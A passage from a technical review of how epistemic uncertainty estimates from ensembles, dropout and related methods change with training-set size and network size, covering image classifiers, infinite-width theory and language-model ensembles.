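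*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) also reports a trend in the wrong direction. In some of its experiments with ensembles and dropout networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, epistemic uncertainty collapsed when there was little training data, although it should have been high. A power law fitted only to larger values of N would miss this collapse.

### How much a short sweep can establish

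In most of these sweeps, the largest N is four or five times the smallest. If N is measured in quarters of the dataset, the curves 1/√N, 3/(N + 2) and 1/3 + 2/(3N) all fall by half between 25% and 100% of the data.

| Share of the dataset | 1/√N | 3/(N + 2) | 1/3 + 2/(3N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
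| 100 times the dataset | 0.050 | 0.007 | 0.335 |
| Eventual exponent | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Within the measured range, neither alternative differs from the power law by more than about 6%. At 100 times the dataset size, the highest curve is about 45 times the lowest. A measured slope of 0.5 could therefore come from a model whose uncertainty shrinks at the classical rate once the prior has lost its influence, or from one whose uncertainty levels off above zero.

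The vision transformer's curve illustrates the difficulty. Rosso and colleagues plot it once with all the subsets and once without the smallest one, to show the decline at large N more clearly. If the uncertainty followed a single power law, leaving out a point would change the slope only through noise.

This matters most for their proposal to extrapolate. For WideResNets on CIFAR-10, they extend the fitted line to larger N and read off where the variance of the predicted probabilities would reach a chosen threshold. An engineer could use this to estimate how much data would make the members' predictions indistinguishable at a given numerical precision. If the variance is U₀ at N₀ examples and the target is U, the required number is

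$$N = N_0\left(\frac{U_0}{U}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

Suppose the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities is 1 percentage point at N = 50,000 and the engineer wants to reduce it to 0.1 percentage points. The variance must then fall by a factor of 100.

| Exponent γ | Training examples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 110 million |
| 0.5 | 500 million |
| 0.4 | 5 billion |

Estimating the required number of examples would take a very precise value of the exponent. If each of the four points varies independently by 5% between training runs, the fitted exponent has a standard error of about 0.05, so two standard errors on either side span 0.4 to 0.6. Across that range, the required number of examples varies by a factor of 46, even if the power law is exactly right. Predicting the uncertainty at twice the current N is much safer, because an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes that prediction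 by only 7%.

### Longer sweeps on small problems

Small problems allow experiments to cover a wider range of N. The two moons test by Rosso and colleagues varied N by a factor of 100, from 5 to 500, which was enough to show the curves bend towards 1/N. A sweep over a factor of four could have missed the bend. But the network had at most about 250 weights, so the test can't show whether a ResNet trained on 50,000 photographs is near the 1/N regime.

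They also trained a very small version of GPT-2, a transformer language model, on modular arithmetic, where the network must give the remainder after division by a fixed number. With a modulus of 97, for example, 50 + 60 gives 13. The network had two layers and trained for 10,000 passes over the data with a dropout rate of 0.1. They used this network to test extrapolation to larger datasets, and they list not having run more such tests as a limitation.

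Modular arithmetic has an advantage over photographs because every question has one correct answer, so the true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. But networks can learn the rule abruptly. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. If a network finds the rule only above some value of N, its uncertainty may drop suddenly there, and a line fitted to smaller datasets would not predict the drop. The number of questions is also limited. A modulus of 97 allows only 9,409 ordered pairs of numbers, so a large enough training set contains every possible test question.

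### Is epistemic uncertainty still significant on large datasets?

Rosso and colleagues' main conclusion is that even a large dataset is typically not enough to make epistemic uncertainty negligible. They address it to sceptics who see no need for Bayesian methods when data are plentiful.

Their dropout results are weak evidence for this. Dropout at a fixed rate can produce a large spread even when the exact posterior has almost none, as the one-weight example shows, so a positive dropout estimate at N = 50,000 doesn't prove that the posterior is still wide. Verdoja and Kyrki also tested larger networks and concluded that the amount of training data does not affect the dropout estimate, so the engineer has to adjust the dropout rate to get the right level. On CIFAR-100, however, the estimate fell as N grew. The position of the dropout layers may explain part of the difference. Verdoja and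 Kyrki applied dropout just before the last linear layer, where the spread depends strongly on the size of the output, and they note that adding nonlinear layers after it can weaken this effect.

The best defence of the conclusion is that the members of deep ensembles, which have no dropout rate to keep their predictions apart, still disagreed after training on all of CIFAR-100. However, an ensemble's disagreement can also come from the scale of its starting weights, as in Young's linear models. Rosso and colleagues also don't define "negligible", and what counts as negligible depends on the use. A disagreement of 0.01 nats may not matter for sorting holiday photographs but could matter for a medical diagnosis.

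Their measurements show that the estimates from several common estimators usually decline with N but remain well above zero on standard image datasets. An engineer who uses one of these estimators can't assume that 50,000 images will bring the estimate close to zero. Checking whether the networks' epistemic uncertainty is really that high requires data for which the truth is known.

### A sweep with known label probabilities

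Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, created such data with normalising flows. A normalising flow is a reversible network that turns random noise into images and can also compute the exact probability density it assigns to any image. They trained one flow for each class of AFHQ, a collection of about 15,000 photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, and then froze the flows and used them to generate new images. Bayes' rule gives the exact probability that a generated image belongs to each class:

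$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,\pi_y}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,\pi_{y'}}$$

where π_y is the share of class y. They did the same for ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. They then trained ordinary classifiers on the generated images and measured the KL divergence of each classifier's predictions from the exact probabilities. They call this divergence epistemic error. It is the distance from the truth, so it includes any bias that the members of an ensemble would share.

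On AFHQ they varied N from 100 to 10,000, and on ImageNet up to 45,000, with three runs for each setting. The fitted exponents were far below the classical value of 1:

| Network | AFHQ | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.039 ± 0.007 | 0.019 ± 0.006 |
| ViT-Base (a vision transformer) | 0.032 ± 0.010 | 0.018 ± 0.004 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.030 ± 0.008 | 0.003 ± 0.003 |
| Swin | 0.030 ± 0.005 | 0.027 ± 0.010 |
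| MobileNetV3 | 0.135 ± 0.025 | rises, then falls |

With an exponent of 0.039, a hundredfold increase in data removes only 16% of the error. But a separate AFHQ table for a smaller network, ResNet-18, shows a much faster decline:

| N | ResNet-18 (nats) | Exponent since the previous row | Vision transformer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.160 | | 0.131 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| 5,000 | 0.058 | 0.27 | 0.099 |
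| 10,000 | 0.033 | 0.81 | 0.117 |
| 40,000 | 0.026 | 0.17 | 0.117 |

Between the first and last rows, ResNet-18's exponent is 0.30, almost eight times the fitted value for ResNet-50. Network size might explain some of this gap, but such a large difference between two ResNets on the same task makes it hard to trust either number as a general rate.

Khorasani and colleagues describe ResNet-18's decline as a clean power law, but the exponent varies between 0.17 and 0.81 across intervals. A researcher who measured only from 10,000 to 40,000 images, a fourfold range like that of the CIFAR sweeps, would get an exponent of 0.17 instead of 0.30. The vision transformer barely improved, and its error was higher at 40,000 images than at 5,000. Khorasani and colleagues attribute this to the lack of pretraining, since vision transformers usually need large datasets to learn basic visual structure.

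They also argue that epistemic error keeps shrinking after the total loss has levelled off, because unavoidable noise dominates the total at large N. Their ResNet-18 figures for AFHQ don't support this. The noise there is only 0.012 nats, so at N = 40,000 the epistemic error of 0.026 nats still makes up about two thirds of the total loss, and a decline in it would be clearly visible in the total. On ImageNet the noise is about 0.10 nats, which could hide more of a decline.

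The ImageNet curves were less regular. Between 2,000 and 10,000 images (2 to 10 per class), the decline in epistemic error stalled, and MobileNetV3's error rose sharply before falling again. Khorasani and colleagues suggest that the network was overconfident at small N, which made its error look lower than it was. This explanation is hard to accept because confident mistakes increase the KL divergence from the truth.

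Despite these problems, the experiment supports part of what Rosso and colleagues claim. The classifiers' distance from the truth fell much more slowly than 1/N, so slow decline in this range is not just a fault of dropout or ensembles. Disagreement between networks could still fall faster, because networks that all make the same mistakes can come to agree while remaining wrong. Part of the distance may also be overconfidence, which rescaling the logits can often reduce without more data.

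The generated images are also not real photographs. The three AFHQ classes are almost perfectly separable, and an ideal classifier would misclassify only 0.23% of the generated images. A dataset with more ambiguous images could give different exponents.

### Regression and scientific data

The few measurements outside image classification also give different rates. Kendall and Gal's dropout estimates on familiar photographs imply an exponent of 0.74 for predicting distances in outdoor scenes and 0.26 for labelling objects in street photographs. Each exponent was estimated from only two values of N, but the difference again suggests that no single exponent applies to all tasks.

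Elsharkawy, Kahn and Hooberman, in *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, studied how the random starting weights affect the test loss on two tasks. The networks either classified MNIST digits or estimated a particle's energy from the signals in a calorimeter, a detector that absorbs the particle. They computed the mean and variance of the loss for infinitely wide networks and compared them with results from ensembles of finite-width networks.

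The mean loss and its standard deviation both followed scaling laws in N. For large enough N, their ratio was constant at both infinite and finite width, so the standard deviation has the same exponent as the mean loss, and the variance has twice that exponent. For example, if the loss falls as 1/√N, its variance between networks falls as 1/N.

A physicist could use this to predict how much the result will vary between training runs on a larger dataset. But the loss could vary little between runs while the networks still disagreed about individual predictions, because two networks can have equal losses and make errors on entirely different inputs.

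### Power laws in the number of ensemble members

An older line of work found power laws in the size of the ensemble instead of N. Lobacheva and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, measured how the loss falls as an ensemble gains members. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the averaged prediction gives to the correct label. For M members it approximately followed

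$$\text{loss}(M) = c + b\,M^{-a}$$

where c is the loss of an infinitely large ensemble. For VGG, an older type of image classifier, on CIFAR-100, the fit gave a = 0.83, b = 0.83 and c = 0.81. A single network then has a loss of 1.64, five networks have 1.03 and ten have 0.93.

This law comes from averaging and does not depend on how fast the networks learn. If each member independently gives the correct label a probability with mean μ and variance v, the average of M members has variance v/M. Because the logarithm in the loss is curved, that variance adds about v/(2μ²M) to the loss. The exponent a is therefore 1 for large M at any fixed N. The measured 0.83 is lower because the approximation is inaccurate for small ensembles.

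The law's constant b depends on how much the networks disagree. It is the gap between the loss of one network and that of an infinite ensemble, which would be zero if all the members agreed. Fitting b at several values of N would therefore give another scaling curve for epistemic uncertainty, but the networks would need to be calibrated first. When Lobacheva and colleagues rescaled the logits to minimise the loss, b fell from 0.83 to 0.31 while c hardly changed, so more than half of the apparent benefit of a large ensemble had come from correcting overconfidence.

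Ensemble size also affects the results of Rosso and colleagues, who compared ensembles of 5 and 10 members. A finite ensemble underestimates disagreement because it compares its members with their own average. When disagreement is small, the mutual information for M members is on average 1 − 1/M of its value for an infinite ensemble, or 80% for five members and 90% for ten. This factor is the same at every N, so it lowers the curve without changing its slope.

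## Experiments that vary the size of the network

A larger network can fit the same data in more ways, so one might expect it to have more epistemic uncertainty. Fellaji and Pennerath start from this reasoning in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*. The classical formula P/(2N) also implies that, for the same amount of data, ten times the parameters gives ten times the epistemic uncertainty.

Under exact Bayesian inference, epistemic uncertainty need not increase with the size of the network, because many of the extra weight settings compute functions that the smaller network could already compute. If the prior variance of each weight is inversely proportional to the width of its layer, the network approaches a Gaussian process as it widens. For a given training set, the Gaussian process has a fixed uncertainty at each input, so the network's exact epistemic uncertainty should level off. In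 experiments, however, disagreement often falls as the network widens.

### The epistemic uncertainty hole

Fellaji and Pennerath varied the width of the network and the amount of data together. Their networks had two hidden layers. For each combination, they trained an ensemble of ten networks and a single network with a dropout rate of 0.5. They ran the dropout network 30 times on every test image.

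On MNIST, epistemic uncertainty fell as N grew, as expected, but it also fell as the networks became wider. On CIFAR-10, it was highest along a diagonal from small networks with few images to large networks with many. It was low for small networks with many images, as expected, but also for large networks with few images, where it should have been highest. This second region is the "hole". At a given N, the wider networks were more accurate, so a failure to train does not explain it.

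They also trained an ensemble of ten ResNet-18s on subsets of CIFAR-10. Epistemic uncertainty rose with N up to about 1,000 images, then fell. With large training sets, the ensemble was clearly more uncertain about the test images it misclassified than about those it classified correctly, but with small ones its uncertainty was about the same for both.

To test detection, Fellaji and Pennerath showed the MNIST networks pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and the CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The MNIST networks were always more uncertain on average about the clothing than about digits, although the ensembles' margin narrowed as their networks grew. On CIFAR-10, large networks trained on many images detected the house numbers well. But the AUROC fell below 0.5 for large networks trained on few images and for small networks trained on many, which means these networks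 tended to be more uncertain about familiar images than about house numbers. The hole explains why the large networks failed, but Fellaji and Pennerath have no explanation for the small ones.

### Ensembles of ensembles

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes an explanation for the decline with size. It starts from a simple fact about averaging. Divide many trained networks into groups of m, and let each group make one prediction, the average of its members'. The mutual information then splits into two parts:

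$$\underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{between all networks}} = \underbrace{I(Y;G)}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta \mid G)}_{\text{within groups}}$$

Here G is the group and θ the individual network. As m grows, each group becomes a better sample of all the networks that training could produce. The disagreement within a group therefore approaches the disagreement among all these networks, and the disagreement between groups goes to zero.

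Suppose half of all trained networks give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1. The mutual information computed from individual networks is then 0.37 nats. Averaging the networks in groups of m divides the variance by m, so with groups of 16 the mutual information computed from the group averages is only about 0.02 nats. The networks disagree as much as before, but a researcher who sees only the group averages misses nearly all of the disagreement. Kirsch finds the same effect in random forests, where each forest is an average of decision trees.

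Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, in divisions ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. The networks were Wide-ResNet-28-1 models according to the main text and appendix, but ResNet-50 models according to a figure caption. The proof applies to either. As the groups grew, the disagreement between them about SVHN images shrank towards zero, and the AUROC for detecting those images fell modestly.

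Part of this decline comes from the factor 1 − 1/M, which shrinks when there are fewer groups to compare. Going from 24 groups of one network to two groups of twelve should therefore cut the estimate about 23-fold, but averaging accounts for only a factor of 12. All 24 networks were the same size, so the experiment does not test whether large networks behave like groups of small ones.

### Wider networks on MNIST

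To answer that question, Kirsch repeated part of Fellaji and Pennerath's work using ensembles of ten networks. The smallest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the largest had 128 times as many units in each layer. The table gives the average mutual information for images of familiar digits and unfamiliar clothing. The parameter counts follow from the layer sizes.

| Width | Parameters | Digits | Clothing | Gap | AUROC | Accuracy on digits |
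|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 53,000 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.188 | 0.824 | 98.0% |
| ×8 | 540,000 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.144 | 0.842 | 98.5% |
| ×32 | 3.7 million | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.099 | 0.847 | 98.7% |
| ×128 | 40 million | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.848 | 98.5% |

From the narrowest to the widest network, average uncertainty fell to a quarter for digits and to about half for clothing. The gap between the two averages nearly halved, yet detection improved slightly. This is possible because AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks the images, so halving every image's uncertainty would halve the gap without changing the AUROC. Here uncertainty fell by a larger proportion for digits, so the average for clothing went from about 6 times the average for digits to about 11 times.

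A power law in P fitted through the first and last rows has an exponent of 0.21 for digits and 0.11 for clothing. But uncertainty about clothing barely changed between ×32 and ×128, so extending the power law to larger networks would be risky. Kirsch's table has no error bars, so small differences in AUROC are hard to interpret.

### Does a wide network average internally?

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network is already a kind of ensemble, an idea called implicit ensembling. Each layer adds up the outputs of many units, much as an ensemble averages its members. An ensemble of wide networks would then resemble an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would agree because each has already averaged out its internal differences.

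Kirsch looked for hidden disagreement by extracting ten smaller networks from one trained network of width ×64. The method left the weights unchanged and learned which rows and columns of each weight matrix to keep, with an objective that rewarded low training loss and different selections for the ten networks. Their disagreement nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks of width ×64, and they detected clothing about as well as an ensemble of narrower networks. But their total uncertainty was worse at detecting clothing than the original network's entropy.

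This result supports the hypothesis less than it appears to. The method explicitly rewards different selections, and changing the strength of that reward could have produced more or less disagreement. Kirsch accepts that recovering disagreement in this way doesn't prove that internal averaging had removed it.

Kirsch also extracted ensembles from large pretrained image classifiers by removing the step that averages over positions in the photograph. The network then gives a separate prediction for each tile of the photograph, up to 49 for the ResNets. Disagreement between tiles helped to identify unreliable predictions in some tests but not others. It is hard to interpret as epistemic uncertainty, because one tile's prediction may depend mainly on a dog and another's on the grass beside it. The predictions could therefore differ even if the network had nothing left to learn from more data.

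The idea that a wide model behaves like an ensemble of narrower ones has better support in a simpler setting. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies linear regression on P random features, which is like a network with a fixed random hidden layer and trained output weights. It proves under mild conditions that, when P exceeds N, the average of infinitely many such models equals a single model with infinitely many features. If P is much larger than N, one model with 5P features also varies about as much between random draws as the average of five models with P features each.

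### A case where the exact uncertainty is known

If the random features are Gaussian, Dern and colleagues show that the variance between models trained on the same data is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \frac{v(x)\,\|h\|^2}{P - N - 1}$$

Here v(x) is the posterior variance of the matching Gaussian process, and ‖h‖² measures the complexity of the function that the infinitely wide model fits. Neither depends on P. With 1,000 training examples, going from 2,000 to 20,000 features cuts the ensemble's variance 19-fold, while the Gaussian process's uncertainty stays the same. The ensemble therefore gets the size of the uncertainty wrong, but it still ranks inputs by uncertainty exactly as the Gaussian process does, because the denominator is the same for every input.

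The formula may also explain the pattern in Fellaji and Pennerath's results on CIFAR-10. It gives a very large variance when P is only slightly larger than N, and a small variance when P is much larger than N. Similarly, they found a diagonal of high uncertainty, with a hole of low uncertainty where large networks were trained on few images. The comparison is only suggestive, because the formula describes linear regression that fits its data exactly, whereas they trained classifiers for a fixed number of passes through the data.

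With more realistic features, the ranking can fail too. Dern and colleagues trained models with 200 ReLU features on six examples and found that the ensemble's variance and the Gaussian process's variance differed substantially in shape. The ensemble's variance still equals the expected squared difference between one model's prediction and that of an infinitely wide model, so it measures how much the prediction would change if the model had more capacity. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) had already observed this in neural networks, where disagreement within an ensemble correlated strongly with the improvement from using a single larger network.

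### Infinitely wide networks need not agree

Kirsch connects implicit ensembling to the theory of the neural tangent kernel and states that infinitely wide networks all reach the same function, whatever their starting weights. In the standard version of that theory, this is not correct. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give the function that such a network computes after training to convergence with squared error:

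$$f_\infty(x) = \mu(x) + f_0(x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1} f_0(X)$$

Here X is the set of training inputs, Θ is the neural tangent kernel, and f₀ is the random function the network computes before training. The term μ(x) is the same for every network. The last two terms cancel at the training inputs, so all the networks fit the data. At other inputs they generally don't cancel, and the networks disagree because they started from different functions.

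For example, suppose there is one training input. Before training, the networks' outputs have variance 1 both there and at a new input, with a correlation of 0.5. If the kernel carries 30% of a change at the training input over to the new input, the variance at the new input after training is

$$1 - 2 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.3^2 = 0.79$$

Most of the initial disagreement remains even though the networks are infinitely wide. Making the initial outputs ten times smaller would reduce the remaining variance to 0.0079. The variance therefore depends on the scale of the initial outputs, which the engineer chooses before training, as in Young's linear ensembles.

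He and colleagues compare this variance with that of two exact posteriors for noise-free data. It is at least as large as the variance of the Gaussian process that corresponds to training only the last layer, and at most that of the Gaussian process with prior covariance Θ. The predictions of the networks in a standard ensemble therefore still differ in this limit, although their distribution generally doesn't match any posterior. To obtain the posterior with the larger variance, He and colleagues add a fixed random function to each network before training, which supplies the missing variance.

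Infinitely wide networks give the same predictions if their initial outputs are zero. In the formula by Dern and colleagues, the output weights effectively start at zero, so the variance vanishes. Initial outputs also vanish in another infinite-width limit, in which the network continues to learn new features. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that sufficiently wide networks give similar predictions even on individual inputs under this scaling, but not under neural tangent scaling.

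Kirsch's claim is therefore right for some infinite-width limits but not for the one Kirsch cites. In the MNIST experiments, disagreement about images of clothing stopped falling once the networks were 32 times the original width, so the results are at least as consistent with some disagreement remaining in the limit as with all of it disappearing.

### Confident predictions in small ensembles

Another explanation does not require internal averaging. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small ensemble of confident networks can produce only a limited amount of measured epistemic uncertainty.

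Suppose an ensemble's averaged prediction is 98% "cat" and 2% "dog", which gives a total uncertainty of 0.098 nats. With five members, the epistemic part is largest when four are certain of "cat" and the fifth gives "dog" a probability of 10%. The fifth member's own uncertainty counts as aleatoric, so the epistemic part is at most about a third of the total.

| Members | Largest possible epistemic part (nats) | Share of the total |
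|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.033 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.048 | 49% |
| 50 | 0.098 | 100% |

With 50 members, one can be certain of "dog" and the other 49 certain of "cat", so all the uncertainty can be epistemic. Christensen and colleagues prove that these are the maximum values for two classes and conjecture that the same pattern holds for more classes.

The limit applies to one image at a time, so it has a smaller effect on averages over many images. If 2% of plausible networks are certain of "dog" and the rest are certain of "cat", most five-member ensembles show no disagreement, but about one in ten shows a great deal. The average estimate across all such ensembles is 0.049 nats, half the true value. If only 0.1% of the networks are certain of "dog", the average estimate is about a third of the true value. Growing confidence can therefore lower the measured uncertainty, but this effect alone is unlikely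 to produce the fourfold decline that Kirsch measured on digits.

Christensen and colleagues also trained EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers, with 4 to 41 million parameters on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They kept three of the ten classes out of training and used images from those classes as unfamiliar inputs. With ensembles and with dropout, the estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both fell as the networks grew, while accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar inputs improved. The epistemic share of total uncertainty dropped to about 20% in the largest networks, but adding ensemble members raised it.

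Training time is a possible confounder. It ranged from 200 to 1,200 passes, depending on the dataset and network size, and the members of Young's hidden-bit ensembles stopped disagreeing through longer training alone. Christensen and colleagues don't think the limit on small ensembles is the only cause of the decline.

### ResNets and vision transformers

Rosso and colleagues found three different trends, depending on the estimator and the type of network.

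| Networks, all trained on CIFAR-10 or similar images | Estimator | Epistemic uncertainty as P grows |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets with 11.7 to 60.2 million parameters | variational inference with IVON | rises |
| The same ResNets | dropout at a rate of 0.5 | roughly constant |
| Vision transformers of several sizes | dropout at a rate of 0.5 | falls, with an exponent below 0.2 |

They regard the rise in uncertainty under IVON as expected and suggest that the dropout curve is flat because of a limitation of dropout. They also argue that extra capacity mostly adds redundant weight settings, such as reordered hidden units, which would explain a flat curve. But if that were the only reason, uncertainty should not have risen under IVON either.

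The IVON runs used the effective sample size for the full ImageNet training set, which is about 26 times too large for CIFAR-10. Other things being equal, this makes the variance of each weight too small by the same factor. IVON also adds random noise to every weight. A larger network has more weights, so its predictions may vary more unless the noise per weight shrinks enough to compensate. The rise could therefore reflect the amount of noise added rather than a wider posterior. The IVON and dropout runs also used different learning-rate schedules and numbers of training passes, so the two curves are hard to compare.

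Rosso and colleagues suggest that larger vision transformers learn smoother and more stable features, so that different dropout samples give more similar predictions. Dropout can also produce this trend without any change in what the network has learned, as it does in Verdoja and Kyrki's linear model.

With an exponent of 0.2, a network with ten times the parameters still has 63% of the uncertainty, so even the steepest of these declines is slow. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports similar exponents, about 0.08 to 0.20, for ensembles of language models.

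### Is the uncertainty falling, or only the estimate?

Some of the decline may be real. Larger networks often predict familiar images better, and their exact epistemic uncertainty may well be lower. This explanation fits the EfficientNets best, because their accuracy improved as their uncertainty fell.

This explanation works less well for Kirsch's MNIST networks. As the networks widened, their accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, but their disagreement about digits fell by three quarters. Their uncertainty about clothing also halved, although none of them had been trained on clothing. A wider network has a different prior over functions, so its exact uncertainty could differ somewhat, but extra units provide no new information about clothing. The Gaussian random-feature model avoids this ambiguity because its exact uncertainty stays constant and only the estimate falls.

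The hole on CIFAR-10 is even harder to explain as a real decline in uncertainty. A large network trained on only a few images should have high epistemic uncertainty, and this network's estimates were so poor that they were generally higher for familiar images than for images of house numbers.

The members of an ensemble can also agree too much when the networks are of ordinary size. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examines networks that process data arranged as a graph, such as linked road sensors, and finds that ensemble members give very similar predictions even when the inputs change and errors grow. On one dataset, a Gaussian process model with much more epistemic uncertainty assigned higher probability to the correct answers. The ensemble's agreement on that dataset was a fault of the estimator, because more uncertainty would have improved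 the predictions.

Most of the collapse therefore seems to come from a loss of signal in the estimator. This affects the size of the estimates more than the ranking of inputs, at least when the networks have plenty of training data. A direct test would compare ensembles with long Markov chain Monte Carlo runs at several widths, using the same data and comparable priors.

For now, an engineer should not compare raw ensemble disagreement across network sizes or reuse an alarm threshold after changing the network. With a threshold of 0.15, the average clothing image would trigger the alarm in Kirsch's narrowest ensemble (score 0.228) but not in the widest (0.110). The widest ensemble nevertheless ranks the images slightly better.

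## Measurements on language models

Most networks in these size experiments had fewer than 100 million parameters. Language models are often far larger, and several groups have released families of models that share a design but differ in size and random seed. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo used such families in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (November 2026) to measure how much of a model's avoidable error shows up as ensemble disagreement.

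### Visible and hidden loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its expected loss splits into two parts, as in linear regression. A perfect model would still have the irreducible loss E, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next token. The rest is the reducible loss, which is the average KL divergence of the model's predictions from the true distribution.

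Let L̄ be the average loss of an ensemble's members and L_ens the loss of their combined prediction. Then

$$\bar L - E = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{ens}})}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{ens}} - E)}_{\text{hidden}}$$

The visible part is how much combining the ensemble members' predictions reduces the loss, and it is zero if they all agree. The hidden part is error that remains in the combined prediction, so comparing the members can't reveal it.

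Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine the members' predictions by averaging the log-probabilities of each token and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. The visible part then equals the average KL divergence between the combined prediction and each member's prediction, so they can compute it without knowing the right answer. When the members nearly agree, the visible part is close to the mutual information.

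Suppose the next word is either "rain" or "snow", the true probability of "rain" is 0.7, and two models give it 0.5 and 0.3. Their reducible losses average 0.211 nats. The combined prediction gives "rain" a probability of 0.40 and has a reducible loss of 0.189 nats. The models' disagreement accounts for only 0.021 nats, or 10% of their average reducible loss. The other 90% does not show up as disagreement because both models underestimate the probability of "rain".

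### Both parts shrink with model size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the loss of 77 public checkpoints (saved versions of models) and 98 small checkpoints that they trained themselves to predict text one character at a time. The test text was 96 passages from a web crawl of August 2026, chosen to reduce overlap with the training data. They then fitted power laws in the number of parameters P:

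| Family | Parameters in the fit | Visible exponent | Hidden exponent | Visible part removed by 10 times more parameters | Hidden part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character models | 0.9 to 170 million | 0.08 | 0.17 | 17% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 0.5 to 15 billion | 0.12 | 0.28 | 24% | 47% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.2 to 1.3 billion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 30% | 45% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.08 to 1.3 billion | 0.16 | 0.24 | 31% | 42% |
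| Pythia | 70 to 405 million | 0.20 | 0.29 | 37% | 48% |
| Delphi | 0.4 to 9.7 billion | 0.20 | 0.33 | 37% | 53% |

The hidden part fell faster in every family, so disagreement revealed a growing share of the reducible loss.

The individual exponents are less certain than the overall pattern. Pythia's visible exponent drops from 0.20 to 0.14 if the fit includes its two smallest sizes. The Qwen ensembles pair models from two generations, which also differ in training data and method. In the Delphi family, the training text grew from 1.2 billion to 160 billion tokens as the models grew, so its exponent combines the effects of P and N. The Pythia models were all trained on 300 billion tokens, so they isolate the effect of size better, but over a much narrower range.

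Difficult tokens may explain why disagreement falls so slowly. The researchers grouped tokens by how uncertain a separate model was about them, and used the same groups for Pythia models of every size. As the models grew, disagreement fell faster on easy tokens than on difficult ones. Difficult tokens therefore account for a growing share of the average disagreement, which slows its decline. This does not explain why the decline follows a power law.

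Disagreement was higher than on ordinary web text, in some cases several times higher, for chess games, molecules written as text, folk tunes in text notation and proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. It still fell roughly as a power of P, but with different exponents.

### More training text barely changes disagreement

The character models are the best test of how disagreement changes with N. Training usually ends with a phase in which the learning rate falls, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ran this phase separately for each amount of training text. Intermediate checkpoints of a public model lack this phase, so differences between them reflect both the amount of data and the learning rate.

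Disagreement changed little between 25 and 400 training characters per parameter. Over this 16-fold range, the exponent in N was close to zero.

The disagreement was also much larger than the classical formula predicts. With 200 characters per parameter, P/(2N) is 0.0025 nats per character, but pairs of independently trained models disagreed by 0.024 to 0.053 nats, or 9 to 21 times as much. The formula is only a rough guide because neighbouring characters are not independent and the models are singular. Still, a gap this large suggests that the disagreement comes mostly from the randomness of training rather than a shortage of text. The models in each pair train on the same text, and the learning rate and batch size are the same for every N, so this randomness need not shrink as N grows.

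Longer context had a similarly weak effect. The researchers measured disagreement on fixed passages from books while varying how much of the preceding text the models were given. For the Qwen pairs, disagreement fell sharply over the first few tokens. Beyond about 16 tokens, each doubling of the context reduced it by only 0.001 to 0.002 nats per token, up to 32,768 tokens. For models trained on C4, disagreement rose slightly. The classical 1/N prediction does not apply here, because the text of a book is not a series of independent examples of one task.

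### Is the reducible loss really epistemic?

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the reducible loss epistemic on the assumption that the models are calibrated. A model is fully calibrated if, among all contexts that receive the same prediction, each token appears as often as the model predicts. The reducible loss then equals the information about the next token that the context contains but the prediction leaves out. For example, a model that always predicts the overall frequency of each token is calibrated but uses none of the information in the context. In an uncalibrated model, part of the reducible loss comes from miscalibration, which one could correct by adjusting the outputs.

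Calibration was tested by training correction functions that took only a model's predictions as input, then checking whether the corrected predictions had a lower loss on new text. The reductions were below 1% of the estimated reducible loss for the character models and below 0.34% of the total loss for 45 public models. For the smallest Delphi model, the best correction removed about 0.6% of the reducible loss.

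This is good evidence for the character models, which choose among only 256 symbols and had two million test characters. It is weaker for the public models, which choose among at least 50,000 tokens and had fewer than 100,000 test predictions each. Even if one correction fails to help, a better one may exist. But the split into visible and hidden loss and the exponents for disagreement hold whether or not the models are calibrated.

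### How much depends on the irreducible loss?

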